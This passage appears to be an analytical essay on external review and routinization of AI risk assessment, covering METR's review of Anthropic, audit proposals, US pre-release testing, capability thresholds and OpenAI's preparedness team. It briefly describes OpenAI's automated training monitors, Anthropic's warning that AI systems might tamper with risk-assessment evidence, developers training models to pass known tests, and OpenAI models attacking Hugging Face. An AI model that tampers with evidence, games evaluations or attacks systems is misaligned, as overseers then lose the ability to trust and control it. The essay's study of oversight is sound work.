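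METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, along with Anthropic's internal training metrics and staff surveys, and could ask the company's researchers how to interpret them. METR also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees. An outsider who tracks only public releases can't tell how long a model has been used to help build its successor.

METR's access had limits. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. On October 15, during the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace.

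Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

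Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives reasons for keeping some information from the public. Some safety information would help people who want to misuse the models, and details of computing power and training are commercially valuable. Evaluators can read all of this privately and publish their conclusions, just as financial auditors at many companies see bank records that shareholders never will.

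Readers therefore can't redo METR's analysis the way a rival actuary could redo an insurer's after 1870. The people Porter studied used numbers so that strangers wouldn't have to take their word for things. METR published plenty of numbers too, but for much of the argument readers still have to trust its competence and honesty, and METR in turn had to trust that Anthropic's records were accurate and complete.

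How much weight METR's word deserves depends on how likely METR was to find a problem. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding something serious, and outside reviewers report that they found nothing. The reader should lower that estimate to about 5% if the reviewers would have found four out of five such problems, but only to about 17% if they would have found one in five. A reader who doesn't know what the reviewers saw can't tell which figure applies, so it matters that METR described its access in such detail.

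A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic's February report on automated research had no redactions for METR to comment on, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic hadn't published. METR didn't assess whether leaving these out was appropriate. By contrast, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the redactions as well as the argument.

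### When Anthropic has to let someone in

Most of this access was voluntary. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can declare that the public version omits too much.

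Anthropic's November announcement makes the external review requirement harder to apply. The requirement refers to models that cross the threshold, but Anthropic based the announcement on its expectations of future models, not on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could therefore arguably publish a heavily redacted report on Mythos 5.2 without external review.

The policy has some protections against this. The Trust can request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, so many people inside the company could criticize a misleading public version. The reviewers must also say publicly whether they think the redactions are justified. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no established organizations or procedures exist for it.

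Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* to make such reviews routine and grade them on four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much each review can establish. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to run an audit at either of the top two levels.

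METR's autumn assessment used interviews and internal data, which brought it closer to the second level, but METR studied only one question and depended on Anthropic's records to answer it. A published grade would help readers without time to read the details of METR's access.

Brundage and colleagues share Power's worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own tests instead of confirming the company's, and to withdraw a conclusion automatically when the facts behind it change. An audit could be out of date within days if the company changes its safeguards. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its misleading accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million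 from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it.

Another layer of auditing has a purpose here, because an AI company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. After losing an argument with a strict auditor, it might hire a different firm the next year. Power would still recognize the pattern of responding to a failed audit with more auditing.

Independent auditors are also hard to find because so few people understand the subject. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports. These moves are reasonable, but an auditor who hopes to work for an AI company may hesitate to criticize it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a waiting period for people moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction.

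### Decisions without published criteria

The US federal government has influenced releases without publishing how it decides. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

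In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

There are reasons for some secrecy. Officials may rely on classified intelligence about who wants to misuse a model, and a developer that knew the exact tests could train its models to do well on them. Officials with wide discretion can also act within days on a danger that no rule covers.

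The government could publish its criteria without publishing its tests, just as driving examiners tell learners which mistakes will fail them without revealing the route. Without published criteria, another developer can't tell whether officials would treat its model the same way, and the public can't tell whether Anthropic's models were more dangerous than rival models or the company was out of favor. Outsiders also can't check whether the June 12 or July 1 decision was a mistake.

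Porter would expect this from officials who don't need anyone's agreement. The French engineers could also keep most of their reasoning to themselves, because few people could demand it. METR, by contrast, explains its methods and will lose its reputation if it is often wrong, but it can't stop a release.

### One scale for every company

If every company used the same thresholds, outsiders could compare their models and would notice if one company interpreted its rules more generously than the others. Biology laboratories share a scale like this. A laboratory at biosafety level 4, the highest, needs features such as sealed rooms and filtered air, and an inspector can check for them without deciding how dangerous Ebola is. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on this system in 2023.

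Biosafety levels work partly because the hazard changes slowly. The precautions that protect a laboratory worker from Ebola this year will almost certainly work next year. An AI model's abilities can change when its developer gives it new tools, and its successor may arrive within months. In 2026, Anthropic stopped using its levels for future models.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of scale in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman ask AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argues that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind, and points out that it paused work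 on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

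Perplexity has advantages over an exam. Models can't reach a perfect score on ordinary text, because nobody can predict every word, so perplexity should keep distinguishing between models after a test like ExploitBench has become too easy for them. Calculating it also takes little computing power, and an outsider with access to a model's probabilities could repeat the calculation.

How well a model predicts text is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Further training by reward can make a model much better at hacking without improving its text prediction, and may even make its text prediction worse. A model that memorized the test passages would look more capable than it is. Companies also divide text into different units, so they would have to agree on a common one before comparing scores. If there were a limit on the score, a developer would want its model to look less capable, and could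 easily make it worse at predicting text.

The proposal also leaves out most of what would make a threshold enforceable. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if they didn't. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh for an opening proposal to competitors. But OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and it released Astra after monitoring had become less reliable. Someone other than the developer would have to decide when monitoring had become too weak.

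Anthropic also recommends in its policy that third parties eventually decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their models and whether the arguments are good enough, and that countries agree on similar standards of evidence. Companies would then have a common judge, but they would not have to meet the same numerical risk threshold. Two companies could still make very different arguments, and the judge would need enough expertise to compare them.

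The case against fixing thresholds now is that legislators may choose badly and then find the choice hard to undo. Even a threshold that only determines which models a law covers, such as California's 10^26 operations, can quickly become outdated. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a rate Anthropic uses as an example, then after two years a developer could match a model that had needed 10^26 operations with about 1.1 × 10^25. The new model would fall below California's threshold. The state plans to review its definitions every year, but the legislature would still have to change them.

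Acting early could entrench ineffective policies, and acting late could leave people exposed to serious harm, which Ziosi calls an evidence dilemma. SB 53 is partly an attempt to escape this dilemma by collecting incident reports and company frameworks now, so that legislators will know more when they write stricter rules. This works only if the evidence arrives before the harm and companies report incidents that make them look bad.

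Martino Lena thinks regulators would be too optimistic if they tried to set fixed safety standards while the technology changes this fast. She proposes that, in the meantime, the EU's AI Office publish a list of the judgments developers have to make that science can't settle, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Each developer would have to record what it chose and why. Parliament required something close to this of insurers in 1870. The regulator could see when two companies counted refusals differently and ask each to explain, without having to know the right way to count them.

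## What routinization does to experts and their authority

If a developer records its experts' choices, as Martino Lena proposes, regulators can question them. The record also describes the experts' work, which makes it easier for someone else to do. Max Weber, the German sociologist who named routinization, thought that any authority tied to particular people must go through a change like this to outlast them.

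### Authority without the founders

In *Economy and Society* (1922), Weber described charismatic authority, which people accept because they believe a leader has extraordinary gifts. A prophet's followers need no rulebook while the prophet is alive to answer questions. When the prophet dies, the followers want the movement to continue, and those who work for it want to keep their positions. They might look for a successor with the right signs, as Tibetan monks do for a new Dalai Lama, or attach the authority to an office. For example, a Catholic priest's sacraments are valid because a bishop ordained him, whatever his personal qualities.

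Weber saw that following the rules of an office can conflict with what people want from those rules. A decision is formally rational when officials reach it by applying general rules, so that others can predict the result. It is substantively rational when it serves the values people care about. A court that enforces every signed contract is predictable, but it will also enforce one that a hungry worker signed because he had no alternative.

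OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, explaining that it wasn't a frontier model, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. The model may well have added little danger, but OpenAI's explanation was about the model's category rather than its danger. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing a safety report in which it described the tool as a frontier model.

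Weber's account fits the founders of AI companies better than the experts who test models. Some people joined or defended Anthropic because they trusted its leaders to stop if a model became too dangerous. A security researcher could show that an attack worked, so nobody had to believe the researcher had extraordinary gifts. Weber associated authority based on technical knowledge with bureaucracy.

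Anthropic's founders also haven't left. Dario Amodei and another co-founder still make its final release decisions, so its rules have never had to work without them. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause 29 months after making it, whereas Weber thought an established bureaucracy was extremely hard to destroy.

### Why experts benefit from unwritten work

The sociologist Andrew Abbott studied how occupations keep others from taking over their work. In *The System of Professions* (1988), he divides that work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. A doctor diagnoses by classifying symptoms and treats by choosing among known remedies. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the diagnosis alone doesn't determine the treatment.

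Abbott thought a profession's hold on its work was strongest when the work required a moderate amount of inference. If every diagnosis leads straight to one treatment, a cheaper worker can look up the treatment in a table. But clients can't tell expertise from guesswork when every case needs reasoning that only the expert can follow. Roger Boisjoly had this second problem before the *Challenger* launch, when he couldn't put his worry about the seals into a form that NASA's managers would accept.

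OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level, so experts no longer have to argue that a model able to attack many well-defended systems needs more protection. They still have to judge whether a model that has successfully attacked one browser and one operating system could attack "many" such systems.

Haroun Jamous and Bernard Peloille (1970) described a similar balance as a ratio of indeterminacy to technicality. The technical part of a job is what practitioners can state as rules and teach. The indeterminate part is what the rules don't cover, and people attribute it to the practitioner's talent or experience. Jamous and Peloille studied French teaching hospitals, where senior clinicians defended their position against laboratory researchers by stressing their personal skill at the bedside.

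The ratio wasn't meant to be calculated precisely, but a rough example shows how it works. If a team can write instructions for 16 of the 20 steps in an evaluation, its ratio is 4 to 16. Once other people can do those 16 steps, the team's special authority depends on the remaining four.

Experts therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much of their work can't be written down, as the British actuaries may have done in 1853. A company can test this claim by giving newcomers the written procedure and comparing their conclusions with the experts' on the same transcripts. If the two groups agree on 95 out of 100, most of the work can be written down, although the other five might be the dangerous ones.

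### Who does routine risk assessment

Other people can sometimes do an expert's work well by following a written procedure. Doctors traditionally decided when a patient on a ventilator was ready to breathe unaided. Marin Kollef and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 357 patients to have this decision made by doctors or by nurses and respiratory therapists following a written protocol. The median time on the ventilator was 35 hours with the protocol and 44 hours with the doctors, and death rates were similar. Jerry Krishnan and colleagues (2004) found no significant benefit from a similar protocol among 299 patients at Johns Hopkins, in a unit with plenty of doctors. The protocol seems to have helped most where a doctor was less likely to be available when needed.

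In AI companies, compliance staff, and then auditors, can check that a report came out on time with the right signatures without knowing much about AI. Legal requirements have also started to determine which dangers a company assesses. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion and nuclear weapons. Its experts removed both from the main list in April 2025, but the separate framework OpenAI wrote for Californian and European law covers harmful manipulation and nuclear risks.

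AI systems could take over much more of the work. OpenAI now monitors its frontier training with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. The detectors pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning and page the safety, security and research teams when a serious violation is likely. People still decide whether the alarm is false, but software selects the activity they review. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

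Anthropic has also used AI for work that involves more inference. Constantin reports that a Claude model reviewed a draft of the August 2026 Risk Report in 24 minutes, with access to internal Slack messages, documents and code. The published report is 186 pages long, so a person would have needed most of a day just to read it. The model's review included a conflict-of-interest disclosure, since the report assesses the dangers of Claude models.

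A nurse who takes over a decision from a doctor gains some of the doctor's authority. When an AI system takes over from an expert, that authority goes to the managers who choose the system and write its instructions. Executives also have more reason to listen to an expert, who can refuse to endorse a report or resign in public, than to software they can replace.

Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and also be good at manipulating evidence. It recommends that developers whose models meet the automated research threshold use very high standards of evidence and consider that AI may have tampered with much of what they know. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met that threshold.

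### Do procedures erode skill?

Experts who hand over their routine work may lose the practice that made them experts, though following a written procedure can also be practice. Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland (2003) distinguish people's general idea of a routine, such as "how we hire", from what particular people do each time they carry it out. A written procedure is an artifact that guides the routine and may not match either one. Someone who is hiring might adjust the official steps for an unusual applicant and come away with a slightly different idea of how to hire.

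In the same way, an evaluation team that runs a procedure on each new model keeps its skills current and can teach them to newcomers. The written procedure might tell a newcomer to rerun a failed task, and while doing so the newcomer can ask an experienced colleague which failures look suspicious and why. If nobody runs the procedure for a year, the company still has the document but may have lost what the colleague would have explained.

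Meeta Prasad and colleagues (2011) tested whether protocols leave medical trainees knowing less. They compared how 553 doctors from 88 American critical care programs scored on the ventilator questions in their certification exam. In 42 of the programs, hospitals had used two or more ventilator protocols for at least three years. Doctors from those programs averaged 497, as did doctors from the others, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −16 to 16. There was no sign that protocols had reduced the doctors' knowledge, though the exam didn't measure how well they treated patients.

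Other studies suggest that a decision aid can help inexperienced doctors without teaching them to manage alone. Adams and colleagues (1986) studied 16,737 patients with sudden abdominal pain at eight centers where a computer helped doctors make diagnoses. The share of first diagnoses that were correct rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. In an earlier trial, de Dombal and colleagues (1974) found that the share of appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4% while doctors used the computer. After the trial ended, the rate rose back toward its old level.

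The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centers introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, so a lack of training can't explain the drop.

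But the study had no control group, and the patients or the doctors' workload might have changed. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, also below the original rate. That suggests at least some of the decline had another cause.

Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, though they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental work that the automation usually did, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognizing when an instrument had failed.

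For AI evaluators, the equivalent mental work is noticing that a result is wrong. If staff read only the transcripts an AI system flags, they will see very few ordinary ones and none of the problems the system missed. They could also read a random 500 of every 100,000 unflagged transcripts. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts contained a serious problem, the sample would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them. This would give staff practice and test the AI system, although staff might still fail to recognize the problem when they read it.

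### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Written procedures are also supposed to protect safety work when experts leave, as many have at OpenAI. OpenAI's December 2023 framework established a Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks. OpenAI moved the team's first leader, Aleksander Mądry, to another research job in July 2024, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, but by April 2025 had left to work on healthcare applications.

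An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had spread preparedness work across several teams and brought its governance under the Safety Advisory Group. The group's chair serves a one-year term, meant to combine continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". In December 2025, OpenAI was looking for someone to lead the preparedness framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

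In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). In August, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly described the change as "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public.

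OpenAI denied this on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for its original story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026).

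Nobody disputes that different senior staff are responsible for different dangers. In the original version of the article, Constantin objected that no single team now had a view of all the risks. OpenAI can reply that Jain has one, but an executive with other responsibilities may not be able to replace a team whose main job was to compare the risks.

Dividing work among specialists can also make a company more vulnerable to departures. Suppose six people each know how to assess every danger, and each has a 30% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all six leave within two years is about 2%. If the company instead has two specialists for each of three dangers, the chance that it loses both specialists for at least one danger is about 59%. Both figures assume that people leave independently and train no replacements. Good written procedures would make those losses less damaging.

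The framework kept working after July. About a week after the reported breakup, it led OpenAI to pause some of its work on Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company had concluded only the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days, that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. OpenAI designated the model as Critical on September 1, under a definition that predated the reported breakup.

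That is decent evidence that a threshold can outlast the people who first applied it, though many of OpenAI's experts were still there. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the team's work. The 2023 framework also called for forecasting risks and looking for unknown ones. If those efforts had become less thorough after July, no missed deadline or ignored test score would have shown it to outsiders. A decline in the work of OpenAI's mission alignment team, whose job was to promote the company's mission, would have been hard to see for the same reason. OpenAI disbanded that team early in 2026 and moved its seven staff elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

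A written promise also depends on people remembering it. One former employee told Obsolete that even people inside OpenAI had trouble finding out which promises the company had made, whether it had kept them and who was responsible for them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler noticed that the company had dropped a promise to test models fine-tuned for dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Few people inside or outside the company would have known to look for the missing passage.

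David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and argued that AI companies should be as careful as nuclear plants. He told Simon, in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI. The company says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

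Some other experts who left wanted more written rules. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, they wrote to its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They say that they stayed within the working norms of the time, but that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". They asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The letter gives only their side, but it shows how rules can protect experts as well as constrain them, since an employee who has followed a written rule can point to it if a manager later objects.

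Korbak and colleagues had also held roles that would be hard to replace with a document. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. OpenAI had published its proposal for training safety cases only the month before. The method is new and few people have experience with it, so whether OpenAI continues to develop it without Wang will be a better test of codification than Astra was.

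### An office for judgment calls

Anthropic has tried to make expert judgment outlast individual experts by assigning it to a role instead of turning it into rules. Its policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which leaves much of each decision to whoever holds the role. Under the policy, the officer also reviews major contracts, makes sure the safety work has enough resources, and receives reports of rule violations.

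The policy concentrates power in the officer, who interprets it, helps make the final decision under it and can propose changes to it. It provides some protection by letting staff report violations anonymously, and at least one executive who can receive these reports doesn't work under the officer. If a report is about the officer, a board member must be among the people who can receive it. The board also gets a quarterly update on reports.

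Weber's comparison with the priesthood fails here because a sacrament is valid even if the priest is incompetent, but an officer's approval doesn't make a dangerous model safe. A successor would have the power to make judgment calls from the first day, but not necessarily the skill. Courts reduce this problem by publishing the reasons for their decisions, so that new judges can learn from old cases. The six duties the policy lists for the officer don't include keeping a similar record.

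Anthropic hasn't yet tested how well the office works when held by someone who didn't already have power at the company. Sam McCandlish held it first, Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024, and McCandlish now holds it again. Both are co-founders. An officer hired from outside would have the same written authority but might find it much harder to tell Amodei that a model wasn't ready.
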